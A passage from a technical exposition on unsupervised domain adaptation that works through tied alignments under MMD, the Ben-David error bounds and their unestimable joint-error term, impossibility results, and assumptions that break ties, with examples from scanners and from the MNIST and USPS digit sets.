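By the symmetry argument of the previous section, the orthogonal matrices that tie with the correct one correspond to the rotations and reflections that leave the distribution of $z$ unchanged. These rotations and reflections form a subgroup of $O(p)$, the group of all $p \times p$ orthogonal matrices, since composing any two gives another. We can classify affine problems by the size of this subgroup.

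Some distributions have no such symmetry except the identity. An example is a $z$ whose coordinates are independent and skewed, each with a different shape. Reversing an axis would reverse its skew, swapping two axes would swap their shapes, and any other rotation would make the coordinates dependent. The correct $Q$ is then the only one with zero MMD, and enough unlabelled data identify it.

Two clusters of equal size, with centres at $m$ and $-m$ and the same covariance matrix, are the case that matters most for two-class problems. The total covariance of $z$ is the covariance within a cluster plus $mm^\top$, the part due to the distance between the centres. Whitening makes the total equal to $I$, so the covariance within each cluster must be

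$$I - mm^\top.$$

Each cluster's variance is $1 - \lVert m\rVert^2$ along the axis joining the centres and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the clusters are round in the perpendicular directions, however stretched they were before whitening. A rotation or reflection $s$ therefore preserves the mixture whenever $s m = m$ or $s m = -m$, whatever it does to the perpendicular directions. There are two such maps if $p = 1$, four if $p = 2$, and infinitely many if $p$ is 3 or more, because $s$ can then rotate the perpendicular directions through any angle.

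For classification, infinitely many ties are no worse than two. The best classifier for these clusters uses only the sign of $m^\top z$, which shows which side of the midpoint a sample lies on. Every symmetry with $s m = m$ preserves that sign and changes no prediction, while every symmetry with $s m = -m$ reverses it and changes all of them. The developer therefore still lacks only one yes-or-no fact, which is whether the chosen alignment is correct or swaps the two classes.

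At the other extreme, $z$ may follow a normal distribution that is equally wide in all directions. Every rotation and reflection preserves it, so the MMD is zero on all of $O(p)$. The classes may still differ, for instance if samples with a positive first coordinate are diseased and the others healthy. An alignment that tilts this boundary by an angle $\varphi$ has accuracy $1 - \varphi/180°$, which is 83% at 30° and 50% at 90°. A single yes-or-no answer is no longer enough to find the right alignment, because the developer has to determine a whole direction.

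| Distribution of $z$ | Number of tied alignments | What the ties do to the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, skewed coordinates of different shapes | 1 | Nothing |
| Two clusters, 70% and 30%, equal covariance | 1 if $p=1$, 2 if $p=2$, infinite if $p\geq 3$ | All keep the classes |
| Two clusters, 50% each, equal covariance | 2 if $p=1$, 4 if $p=2$, infinite if $p\geq 3$ | Half keep the classes, half swap them |
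| Three equal round clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, $p=2$ | 6 | One keeps all three classes, three swap two of them, two move all three |
| Normal, equally wide in all directions, $p\geq 2$ | All of $O(p)$ | Any accuracy from 0 to 100% for a flat boundary through the centre |

The second row relies on the class proportions being equal in the two domains, which Vega and Greiner assume.

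Real data can also fall between the rows. As two equal clusters move together, their mixture comes to resemble a single round normal distribution, and the axis between them gets harder to find. Whitening removes any information in the first two moments, and the third is zero by symmetry, so the fourth is the lowest that can reveal the axis. Its departure from the normal value, the excess kurtosis, is $-2\lVert m\rVert^4$ along that axis. In the earlier scanner example, where the centres were four standard deviations apart, whitening gives $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 0.8$ and an excess kurtosis of $-1.28$. With centres one standard deviation apart, $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 0.2$ and the excess kurtosis is $-0.08$, one-sixteenth as large. A classifier could still be right 69% of the time on those clusters, but the MMD would have a much weaker signal for finding the axis.

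### Restarts, and what the labels do

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of each domain, keep the first $p$ principal components, and whiten.
2. Start from some orthogonal matrix and adjust it until the MMD stops falling.
3. Repeat the second step from other starting points. Each run yields a candidate $Q$.
4. Choose one candidate.
5. Apply the classifier trained on the whitened source to the target inputs after whitening and rotating them with the chosen $Q$.

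The starting points have to include both rotations and reflections. A rotation has determinant $1$ and a reflection has determinant $-1$, and no continuous path of orthogonal matrices joins the two, so a search by small steps can't get from one to the other.

Without target labels, the developer chooses the candidate with the lowest MMD, but a few labels let the developer choose the candidate whose predictions best agree with them. Vega and Greiner's semi-supervised version uses labels this way, only to choose among finished candidates, so they can't help if no run of the search came near the correct alignment.

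If the starting matrices are uniformly random and every run reaches a zero of the MMD, each run on two balanced clusters ends in the correct half with probability 1/2, because the swapped half is its mirror image. Ten runs all miss the correct half about once in 1,000 attempts. For a round normal distribution, each run stays where it started, and in many dimensions the best of ten random rotations may still be poor.

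### The simulation and the digits

Vega and Greiner first tested the method on 600 simulated points from two Gaussian clusters, with five-dimensional observations. The MMD had four local minima, and the global minimum was the correct alignment. Two balanced clusters with $p = 2$ would give four exact ties. In this simulation, however, the three wrong alignments matched slightly or clearly less well, so a developer with enough restarts could reject them without labels. The result is good evidence that restarts get past local minima, but it doesn't test the unidentifiable case, in which only sampling noise decides which alignment has the lowest MMD.

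The second test used real images. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, the task was to classify USPS images with a classifier trained on MNIST. Vega and Greiner ran the method without USPS labels and then with labels for 10% of the USPS images, trying both 5 and 13 shared dimensions. Their largest improvement from correcting the shift was 48 percentage points.

The results with 13 dimensions and 10% of the labels vary a lot from pair to pair. Accuracy on 8 versus 9 was 94%, compared with a baseline of 48%. On 2 versus 7 it was 80%, 5 points below the baseline, and on 31 of the 45 pairs it didn't change. So the largest gains aren't typical. *Label Alignment Regularization*, a later paper on the same 45 pairs, gives some sense of scale.

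The method in *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) averaged 82.0% accuracy from MNIST to USPS, against 77.9% for a neural network without adaptation. The models differ from Vega and Greiner's, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable, but the average gain of about 4 points is much smaller than their 48. The method trained without labelled target images but used 100 of them to choose its settings.

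The jump on 8 versus 9 doesn't fit the repair of an anti-alignment. A classifier that is right 94% of the time under the correct alignment would be right 6% of the time after a complete swap, but the baseline was 48%, which is close to guessing. That could come from a rotation that is wrong by roughly a right angle, or from a decision boundary that misses the target data. The loss on 2 versus 7 doesn't look like a swap either, since 80% of the predictions were still correct.

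One can't tell from the digit accuracies alone whether a poor result without labels comes from a tie or from a search that stopped at a local minimum. That would also require the MMD of each candidate. There may also be no affine map that relates MNIST to USPS. In that case, even the candidate with the lowest MMD may be wrong, and more unlabelled images won't necessarily correct it.

Going from 5 to 13 shared dimensions adds eight components that may contain details that distinguish similar digits. But the search then has 78 free parameters instead of 10, and can have more local minima. The later components also have less variance than the first ones, and whitening scales them up to the same variance, which amplifies any noise in them.

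The MMD may also become less informative in higher dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) concerns this problem in tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Part of the difficulty here is the kernel width. After whitening, the average squared distance between two independent points is $2p$, or 10 in five dimensions and 26 in thirteen. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 assigns these distances similarities of about 0.007 and 0.000002, so in thirteen dimensions only unusually close pairs contribute much. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to set the width to the median distance between points so that it grows with the dimension. Vega and Greiner kept the width fixed. The effect on their results depends on the value they chose and on how far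 the digits depart from a normal distribution in the extra dimensions.

The number of labels also matters for interpreting the semi-supervised results. With roughly 400 USPS images per pair, 10% is about 40 labels, far more than are needed to choose between a good alignment and its opposite. They are less useful for separating candidates of similar quality. If a candidate's true accuracy is 80%, its accuracy on 40 labelled images has a standard error of about 6 points, so a candidate that is really a few points worse could easily score higher. In five dimensions, 40 labelled target images are also enough to try training a linear classifier without the source data. An improvement over an unadapted source classifier doesn't show whether the alignment would beat this target-only classifier.

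## What error bounds guarantee, and the term unlabelled data cannot estimate

Learning theory gives an upper bound on the target error that holds for any classifier and any two domains. Researchers often cite this bound to justify marginal matching, but one of its three terms depends on the target labels, and matching the marginals can make that term larger.

### The bound and its three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, introduced the bound in 2006. The developer first fixes a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate classifiers, such as all rules of the form "diseased above $t$". Every candidate $h$ then satisfies

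$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + d + \lambda.$$

Here $e_S(h)$ is the error on the source. The divergence $d$ compares the two marginals. It is the largest difference between the domains in how often two candidates disagree:

$$d = \max_{h',h''\in\mathcal{H}} \big|P_T(h'(x)\neq h''(x)) - P_S(h'(x)\neq h''(x))\big|.$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single candidate reaches:

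$$\lambda = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big[e_S(h') + e_T(h')\big].$$

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the candidate that attains $\lambda$.

1. If $h$ is wrong about a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $e_T(h) \le e_T(h^*) + P_T(h\neq h^*)$.
2. The rate of disagreement differs between the domains by at most $d$, so $P_T(h\neq h^*) \le P_S(h\neq h^*) + d$.
3. If $h$ and $h^*$ disagree about a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so $P_S(h\neq h^*) \le e_S(h) + e_S(h^*)$.

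Combining the three lines gives the bound.

Labelled source examples are enough to estimate $e_S(h)$. Estimating $d$ takes only inputs, because we can see whether two classifiers disagree without knowing which is right. Two threshold rules, for example, disagree on the readings between their thresholds, so $d$ is the largest difference between the shares of source and target readings in any one interval. Estimates from finite samples add a further error term, which shrinks as the samples grow if $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. For threshold rules it is 1.)

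Unlabelled data cannot estimate the joint error $\lambda$, because it contains $e_T(h^*)$, which depends on the target labels. A developer with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ could use them to measure $e_T(h)$ directly and would not need the bound.

Changing the class $\mathcal{H}$ doesn't solve the problem. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the two constant classifiers, "everyone is diseased" and "everyone is healthy", then $d$ is 0 for any two domains, but $\lambda$ is 1 when half the patients in each are diseased. Adding classifiers never raises $\lambda$, but it can raise $d$. Most later bounds have the same weakness. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates 24 groups of bounds, including this one, and marks 16 of them as containing a term that developers can't estimate. Some of the others rely on stronger assumptions, such as the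 target being a mixture of several labelled sources.

The earlier scanner example shows how the terms behave. Source readings cluster at $-2$ and 2, and target readings at 8 and 12. Each candidate rule labels readings above a threshold $t$ as diseased, and the classifier uses $t = 0$.

| | No alignment | Shift, $t-10$ | Reflection, $10-t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Divergence $d$ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
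| Joint error $\lambda$ | 52% | 5% | 100% |
| Bound on the target error | 154% | 7% | 102% |
| Actual target error | 50% | 2% | 98% |

Without alignment the bound is useless, since no error can exceed 100%. Both alignments reduce $d$ to 0, and a developer without target labels sees the same two numbers, 2% and 0%, in both cases. But the shift lowers $\lambda$ from 52% to 5%, while the reflection raises it to 100%.

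Most deep methods minimise the first two terms and leave out the third, $\lambda$. Leaving it out would be reasonable if $\lambda$ were a fixed property of the problem, but it depends on how the developer maps the inputs into a common space, because the candidates have to work in that space.

### A perfect alignment that ruins a solvable problem

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which $\lambda$ starts at 0 and alignment raises it to 1. The inputs are single numbers:

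- Source inputs are uniform between $-1$ and 0. Those above $-1/2$ belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0.
- Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2. Those below $3/2$ belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0.

The rule "class 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$" classifies both domains perfectly, so $\lambda = 0$ for the class of interval rules.

Now add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between them is 0. In the common space, however, class 1 lies above $1/2$ for the source and below $1/2$ for the target. Whatever a classifier predicts at a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Since both domains are spread over the points in the same way, every classifier $h$ satisfies

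$$e_S(h) + e_T(h) = 1.$$

A classifier that is perfect on the source is therefore wrong on the entire target.

For a classifier that is perfect on the source, the bound is 1 both before and after the alignment. Before the alignment, $\lambda = 0$, and $d = 1$ because an interval can contain all the target inputs and none of the source inputs. The alignment lowers $d$, which the developer can measure, to 0, but raises $\lambda$, which they can't measure, to 1.

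The developer would have done better without the alignment. Without it, an interval rule that is perfect on the source must begin at $-1/2$ and end at or above 0, and its target error is between 0 and 50%, depending on where it ends. After the alignment, a rule that is perfect on the source has a target error of 100%.

The failure again comes from two alignments that fit the unlabelled data equally well. Mapping each target input $x$ to $2-x$ instead of $x-1$ also makes the inputs uniform between 0 and 1, but it puts class 1 above $1/2$, as in the source. The two maps differ by the reflection $u \mapsto 1-u$, which leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. Someone who preferred the simpler map would probably pick the shift $x-1$, which is wrong here.

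Covariate shift holds in the original problem because one rule labels both domains. It fails after the alignment, so the alignment created the conflict between the labels. Zhao and colleagues' alignment is a single map that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones. This map merges inputs that a classifier needs to keep apart. For example, it sends both the source input $-0.25$ (class 1) and the target input $1.75$ (class 0) to $0.75$. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) analyses the information that non-invertible maps lose and derives a bound that includes this loss.

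Zhao and colleagues also derive a bound without $\lambda$. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the true labelling rules of the two domains. The third term of their bound is the average difference between $f_S$ and $f_T$, taken over the source or the target inputs, whichever gives the smaller value. This term doesn't depend on the best candidate in $\mathcal{H}$, and it is 0 under covariate shift. But it contains $f_T$, so estimating it also requires target labels. In the example, the alignment raises this term from $1/2$ to 1.

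### A lower bound from the class proportions

If the class proportions differ widely between the domains, no classifier can have a small error on both after a perfect match. Suppose 30% of source patients and 70% of target patients are diseased. Because the mapped inputs have the same distribution, a classifier calls the same share of patients diseased in both domains. If that share is 30%, at least 40% of the target predictions are wrong. Any other share between 30% and 70% splits the same minimum error of 40 percentage points between the two domains.

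Zhao and colleagues prove a version that also covers imperfect matches. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $\Delta_Y$ be this distance between the class proportions of the two domains, and $\Delta_Z$ the distance between the distributions of the mapped inputs. If $\Delta_Y \ge \Delta_Z$, then

$$e_S(h) + e_T(h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta_Y - \Delta_Z)^2.$$

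The argument follows the predictions from one domain to the other. Applying the same classifier to both domains can't make them more different, so the proportions of predicted classes are at most $\Delta_Z$ apart. Within each domain, the distance between predicted and true proportions is at most the square root of the error. By the triangle inequality,

$$\Delta_Y \le \Delta_Z + \sqrt{e_S(h)} + \sqrt{e_T(h)},$$

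and the result follows because $(\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b})^2 \le 2(a+b)$. Using separate maps for the two domains doesn't avoid the bound.

This lower bound can be loose. For proportions of 30% and 70% and a perfect match, $\Delta_Y^2$ is 0.119, so the two errors must sum to at least 5.9%. Counting predictions directly gives a lower bound of 40%.

When the proportions are equal, both calculations give a lower bound of 0, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. This happens even in the example with the two uniform distributions, where half the inputs in each domain belong to class 1 and the two errors always sum to 1. The bound therefore can't detect a balanced anti-alignment. Computing it also requires the target's class proportions, which the unlabelled inputs don't provide without a further assumption.

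Zhao and colleagues then looked for the predicted trade-off in real training runs. They used MNIST, USPS and SVHN (photographed house numbers), three digit datasets with different class proportions. They converted every image to 16 by 16 grey pixels and trained a small convolutional network with DANN, a widely used adversarial method. In all four adaptation tasks they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the source training data rose throughout. They report similar results for larger networks on artificially unbalanced data.

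The decline fits their theory, but the curves alone don't show that unequal proportions caused it. Even with equal proportions, target accuracy would fall if training slowly moved the features of one target digit onto those of a different source digit. A comparison with the same digits resampled to equal proportions would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer without target labels would have trouble stopping at the peak, because source accuracy doesn't show when target accuracy starts to fall.

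### What no learner can do without

The upper bound applies to any classifier, including one trained on the source alone. Ben-David and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can guarantee success when $d$ or $\lambda$ is large, however well it uses the unlabelled target inputs.

The theorems involve three assumptions: small $d$, small $\lambda$ and covariate shift. A learner succeeds if, with high probability, its target error is close to that of the best candidate in $\mathcal{H}$. The upper bound shows that small $d$ and small $\lambda$ together are sufficient for success, provided the learner can find a candidate with low source error. The theorems cover the cases where covariate shift replaces one of these two assumptions.

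**Small $d$ and covariate shift, without small $\lambda$.** The proof uses the alternating points described earlier. Every source point has label 0, and the target points all have label 1 in the first world and label 0 in the second. With 1,000 points per domain and threshold rules that predict class 1 below $t$, $d$ is 0.1% in both worlds, but $\lambda$ is 99.9% in the first and 0 in the second. The classifier that always predicts 0 has no source error in either world, so the bound on its target error is 100% in the first and 0.1% in the second. Its actual target errors are 100% and 0.

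**Small $\lambda$ and covariate shift, without small $d$.** Here a good classifier for both domains exists, but the learner can't tell which one it is. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the classifiers are the same threshold rules. The source inputs are spread evenly over this interval and labelled 1 up to 0.97, 0 from there to 0.99, and 1 above that. The target inputs all lie between 0.99 and 1, at points that alternate with the source points there, and they all have the same label.

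| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence $d$ | about 99% | about 99% |
| Best threshold for both domains | 1 | 0.97 |
| Its source error | 2% | 1% |
| Its target error | 0% | 0% |
| Joint error $\lambda$ | 2% | 1% |

The thresholds 0.97 and 1 both do well on the source, but they label every target input differently. A small $\lambda$ implies that one of them is right on the target, but not which one.

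In both cases, the learner receives the same data in two worlds with opposite target labels, so, by the earlier two-worlds argument, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2.

The second example also shows the danger of weighting source examples to resemble the target. A learner that minimises the ordinary source error picks the threshold 0.97. If it gives more weight to source inputs between 0.99 and 1, where the target lies, most of the weight falls on examples labelled 1, and it picks the threshold 1. Weighting turns a complete failure into a complete success in the first world and does the opposite in the second. Ben-David and colleagues use a very similar pair of examples to warn against relying on weighting.

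*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) describes this kind of difficulty with one function instead of $d$ and $\lambda$. For each $\epsilon$, the function gives the worst target performance among classifiers that come within $\epsilon$ of the best on the source. In the example, an $\epsilon$ of one percentage point is enough for the worst target error to reach 100% in both worlds. The function measures more directly whether good source classifiers remain good on the target, but computing it still requires knowing the target labels.

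These are worst-case results, so adaptation can still succeed when $d$ or $\lambda$ is large. For example, both are large for the unaligned scanner data, which a simple shift corrects.

Dong and colleagues put a prior over the possible truths and study the average case instead. They prove that the remaining uncertainty in the target labels sets a lower limit on any learner's average error. If the two worlds in the example are equally likely, that uncertainty is one bit per label, and no learner can average an error below 50%. If the second world has a probability of only 1%, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits, and always choosing the threshold 1 gives an average error of 1%. The data are the same in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from the prior.

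### One target label or hundreds of other examples

Both constructions satisfy covariate shift only because their source and target points don't overlap. Ben-David and colleagues defend this as realistic, since real problems often have so many possible inputs that the same one is unlikely to occur in both samples. The learner then can't check whether covariate shift holds or use it to copy labels from one domain to the other. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) argues that covariate shift is plausible for X-rays taken on similar equipment, because doctors would probably give the same diagnosis from them. But a guarantee also requires that the source and target inputs overlap or that the developer knows the form of the labelling rule.

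Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, therefore studied a case where the domains do overlap. They allow the learner very favourable assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- Every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. This implies $e_T(h) \le 2e_S(h)$ for every classifier, so learning the source well would be enough.
- The learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the target.

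The third assumption would make the problem easy with labelled target data, and in the example below one label is enough. Without any, the learner may need an enormous sample. Let $s$ be the number of labelled source examples, $t$ the number of unlabelled target inputs and $|X|$ the number of possible inputs. As Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the theorem, there is a class of this kind for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

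$$s + t < \sqrt{\big(1 - 2(\epsilon+\delta)\big)\,|X|}.$$

The theorem requires $\epsilon + \delta < 1/2$. For a million possible inputs and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{600{,}000} \approx 774.6$, so the learner needs at least 775 examples in total. With a hundred times as many possible inputs, it needs ten times as many examples.

A simple construction meets all the conditions and shows where the square root comes from. It splits the million inputs at random into two halves, and labels every input in one half 1 and every input in the other half 0. The source is uniform over all the inputs. The target is uniform over one of the halves, but the learner doesn't know which. All target inputs then have the same label, so either "always 0" or "always 1" classifies them perfectly, and one labelled target example would be enough to tell which.

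Without it, the learner has to wait for a collision, an input that appears in both samples. The source sample gives that input's label, and every target input has the same label. Until then, the learner can barely distinguish the two possibilities, because the halves are random and knowing one input's label is almost no help in predicting another's.

A given source example matches a given target input with probability $1/|X|$, so the expected number of collisions among the $st$ pairs is $st/|X|$. With $k$ examples in total, $st$ is at most $k^2/4$, so collisions remain rare until $k$ is comparable to $\sqrt{|X|}$, as in the birthday problem.

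With 775 examples split evenly, a collision occurs only about 14% of the time. In the other 86% of cases the learner has to guess, so it fails about 43% of the time, when only 10% is permitted. Reducing the failure rate to 10% takes about 1,270 examples of each kind. The formula therefore gives only a minimum, and this case needs more than three times as many examples.

Unlike in the scanner example, more unlabelled data help here. With 10,000 target inputs, about 160 source labels are enough for the same 10% failure rate. If the learner had seen every input in the target half, one source label would be enough, because the label of an input inside that half is the target's label and the label of any other input is the opposite. The answer is identifiable, but finding it can take a very large sample. Ben-David and Urner prove that, in some settings, most of the required examples can be unlabelled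 target inputs, while the number of source labels returns to what ordinary learning needs.

Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, concludes that weighting methods in general require unrealistically large samples. Even images of 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white, allow $2^{256}$ possible inputs, for which the formula requires about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$ examples.

But nobody labels real images by splitting them at random, and two nearly identical pictures usually show the same digit. Ben-David describes a guarantee that relies on this regularity. It requires that covariate shift holds, that the boundaries between classes mostly run through regions with few inputs, and that the source isn't too sparse where the target is dense. The learner can then give each target input the label of the nearest source example. In $p$ dimensions, the part of the error bound that depends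 on the number $m$ of source examples shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/(p+1)}$. Halving that part takes 8 times as many examples in two dimensions and 16,384 times as many in thirteen. The guarantee doesn't cover the scanner that adds 10 to every reading, because covariate shift fails there. Nearly all the target readings, healthy or not, are closest to source readings from diseased patients, so the learner would label them diseased.

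## Assumptions that break the tie without target labels

A developer without target labels can choose between tied alignments by making an assumption that only one of them satisfies. The assumption may concern the class proportions, the shape of the distributions, the size of the change, or the process that produced the data. The chosen alignment is right if the assumption holds, but may be wrong otherwise.

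### Known class proportions

Suppose the developer knows that 70% of patients at both hospitals are diseased. In the scanner example, the source clusters are at $-2$ (healthy) and 2 (diseased), and the target cluster at 12 then holds 70% of the target readings. The shift $t-10$ moves that cluster to 2, where the source also has 70% of its readings. The reflection $10-t$ moves it to $-2$, where the source has only 30%, so the developer can discard the reflection.

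The number of unlabelled readings this takes depends on how uneven the split is. Let $\pi > 1/2$ be the known diseased share, and suppose the clusters are far enough apart that every reading clearly belongs to one of them. The developer takes the larger cluster to be the diseased one. Among $n$ readings, the share in the truly diseased cluster has mean $\pi$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)/n}$. The developer goes wrong if that share falls below 1/2, which has a probability of about

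$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(\pi - 1/2)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}\right).$$

This equals 5% when the expression in brackets is $-1.645$, so

$$n \approx 2.71\,\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{(\pi-1/2)^2}.$$

| Known split | Unlabelled readings for a 5% risk of choosing the wrong cluster |
|---|---|
| 70/30 | 15 |
| 55/45 | 270 |
| 51/49 | 6,800 |
| 50.1/49.9 | 680,000 |

(The clusters in the scanner example overlap slightly, which raises the 270 to about 295.)

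But if the developer allows the proportions to change from 70/30 to 30/70, the shift and the reflection tie again. A developer who wrongly rules that change out will pick the reflection, and more data make this error more likely. For example, if they expect 55% diseased and the truth is 45%, they choose the wrong alignment about 95% of the time with 270 readings.

Choosing the right cluster only requires the same class to be in the majority at both hospitals, even if the proportions differ. But most adaptation methods match whole distributions, so a change in class proportions forces errors, as the previous section showed. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a source with 50% dogs and 50% cats and a target with 25% dogs and 75% cats. An exact match puts some target cats on top of source dogs, so a classifier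 that is perfect on the source is at most 75% accurate on the target.

Their remedy is to stop asking for an exact match. Let $p_S(z)$ and $p_T(z)$ be the densities of the mapped inputs in the common space. Wu and colleagues require only that

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)} \le 1+\beta$$

at every point, for some chosen $\beta \geq 0$. Within that limit, target inputs may be more common than source inputs in some places and rarer in others, but they can't lie where the source has nothing. With $\beta = 0.5$, all the target cats can sit on source cats, where the ratio is $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$.

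This removes the forced mixing but not the tie. If we put all the target cats on source dogs and all the target dogs on source cats, the largest ratio is 1.5 again. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which to their knowledge affects every published adversarial method. To deal with it, they assume that a chain of nearby inputs, all of one class, links most target inputs to a region where the source has examples of that class. They also limit how far the map can stretch distances and require a gap between the two source classes in the common space. If each step in the chain is short enough, no step can cross the gap, so the whole chain ends up on one side.

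However, the chains can lead to the wrong class. If the second scanner adds 4 to each reading, the healthy target cluster moves to 2, where the source's diseased patients are. A method that follows short steps from there will label the healthy target patients diseased.

### An asymmetric shape

Unequal proportions help because they make the distribution asymmetric. With the 70/30 split above, the source readings have a skewness of $-0.59$. The shift leaves the target's skewness at $-0.59$, but the reflection changes it to $+0.59$. Other kinds of asymmetry also work, and Gulrajani and Hashimoto work out which are enough for linear maps in several dimensions.

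Their easiest case allows only rotations and reflections. If the data vary by a different amount along each principal direction, no rotation can exchange two directions without changing the distribution. If the data are also lopsided along each direction, no reflection can reverse one of them unnoticed. General linear maps are harder, since whitening makes the variance equal in every direction and so erases the first clue. Gulrajani and Hashimoto therefore turn to the third moments, the averages $\mathbb{E}[u_i u_j u_k]$ over all triples of whitened coordinates. These form a three-dimensional array, $M$, which we can try to write as

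$$M = \sum_i w_i\; a_i \otimes a_i \otimes a_i,$$

where each $a_i$ is a direction of length 1, each weight $w_i$ is positive, and $a \otimes a \otimes a$ is the array of all triple products of the entries of $a$.

Suppose this decomposition is unique and no two weights are equal. Let $s$ be a rotation or reflection that preserves the distribution.

1. Since $s$ preserves the distribution, it preserves $M$. Applying $s$ to every $a_i$ therefore gives another decomposition of $M$.
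2. The decomposition is unique, so $s$ can only rearrange its terms.
3. The weights all differ, so $s$ can't exchange two terms, and each $a_i$ stays where it is. It can't become $-a_i$, because cubing keeps the minus sign.
4. If the $a_i$ span the whole space, $s$ moves nothing, and at most one linear map matches the distributions.

If the coordinates are independent, the $a_i$ lie along the axes, each pointing towards the longer tail, and the weights are the sizes of the skewnesses. So the condition holds if every coordinate is skewed and no two skewnesses have the same size. A distribution made up of two clusters of equal size and shape fails the condition because all its third moments are 0.

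Third moments are noisy, and finding the decomposition is computationally hard in general. Gulrajani and Hashimoto offer a test, CERTIFY, that avoids computing them. It takes two separate parts of the whitened source data, applies a random rotation or reflection $R$ to one of them, and runs a mapping algorithm to recover $R$. If $s$ were a symmetry, applying $R$ alone or $s$ and then $R$ would give data with the same distribution. Both transformations are equally likely because $R$ is uniformly random, so the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between them. If it lands within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one more than half the time, the two can't be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, and $s$ must be close to the identity. If they were further apart, each trial would succeed with a probability of at most 1/2, and five successes in a row would have a probability of at most 1/32. Five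 successful trials are therefore enough for 95% confidence. On the 70,000 original MNIST images, the resulting bound on the distance between rival maps was 0.56, just above the typical distance to a different digit, 0.51. The earlier figure of 0.16 required the enlarged set of a million images.

Because CERTIFY uses only source data, a pass shows only that the linear maps that match the target to the source are all practically the same. They may still all be wrong. Gulrajani and Hashimoto rule this out by assuming that some permitted map both matches the inputs and preserves the labels.

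If that assumption fails, the shape can select the wrong alignment. Suppose healthy readings at the first hospital follow $N(-2,1)$ and diseased ones follow $N(2,4)$, because the hospital sees every stage of the disease. The second hospital screens people for early signs, so its diseased readings vary less, but its healthy population is more diverse. Its scanner adds 10 to each reading, which gives $N(8,4)$ for the healthy and $N(12,1)$ for the diseased. Half the patients at each hospital are diseased. The reflection $10-t$ matches the source distribution exactly, but it maps the second hospital's diseased readings onto the first's healthy ones, and its healthy readings onto the first's diseased ones. The correct shift, $t-10$, doesn't match the source distribution. With the threshold at 0, the shift would give an accuracy of 91%, while the reflection gives 9%.

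### Keeping the uncertainty instead of removing it

Where several maps remain possible, a developer can carry all of them forward. Let $h_S$ be the source classifier and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of maps that match the inputs. If the correct map is somewhere in $\mathcal{T}$, then for any target classifier $h$,

$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h_S) + \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} P_T\big(h(x) \neq h_S(T(x))\big).$$

Each map gives one labelling of the target, and the second term is the largest disagreement between $h$ and any of these labellings. In the balanced scanner example, a classifier that follows the shift gives every reading a different label from the one the reflection gives, so the bound is 102%. Labelling each patient by a coin toss lowers the bound to 52%. When all the maps give nearly the same labels, a classifier that follows them has a small bound, even if the maps are otherwise very different.

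Because nobody can list every map that a neural network could learn, Gulrajani and Hashimoto approximate $\mathcal{T}$ with the maps from several training runs that start from random initialisations. They call the resulting objective WOMP, for worst-case over maps. A developer can compute it for a finished model or train a new model to minimise it. In the MNIST to USPS experiment described earlier, where the matching objective did not correlate with target accuracy, WOMP ranked the three types of encoder correctly.

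Training with WOMP also made the models less overconfident. On a version of MNIST with red digits in one domain and green digits in the other, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.10, though with a standard deviation of 0.33 over five runs. For models adapted from photographs to quick drawings of the same ten kinds of object, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.04.

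The list of maps may omit the right one. If two maps are tied and each run is equally likely to find either, the probability that eight runs all find the wrong one is 1 in 256. But if the optimiser tends towards the wrong map, all the runs may find it, and the developer will mistake the matching results for certainty.

### Maps that preserve distances

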